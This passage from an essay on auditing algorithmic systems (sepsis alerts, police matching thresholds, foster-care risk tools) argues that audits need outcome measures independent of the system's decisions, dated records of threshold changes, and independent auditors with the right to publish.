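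An audit must also measure the right outcome, and that outcome must not depend on the system's own decision. Foster placement is a poor measure of harm to a child, and a count of possible matches is a poor measure of correct identifications. Wong, Currey and colleagues could count sepsis only in patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so their results left out any patient whose sepsis nobody treated. When the action destroys the evidence, even full access to the records will not reveal such errors.

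A history of changes is just as necessary. An auditor who saw only the police threshold in 2025 would not have known that police chiefs had raised it and lowered it again the year before. With the dates, an auditor could compare results before and after each change, which is often the best evidence available about a threshold without a randomised trial. The history should include pauses, such as Michigan's in April 2020, and updates to the model.

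The people with the best access are often the least independent. Michigan's researchers could see everything because they worked for the institution that ran the alerts. The ACLU was independent of the county but had to work with older data. The National Physical Laboratory had the software but tested it for the Home Office, and the public did not see its findings until more than a year after police chiefs had received them. An outside auditor therefore needs the right to publish as well as to see the data, because otherwise the organisation that chose the threshold can also decide whether anyone learns how it performs.
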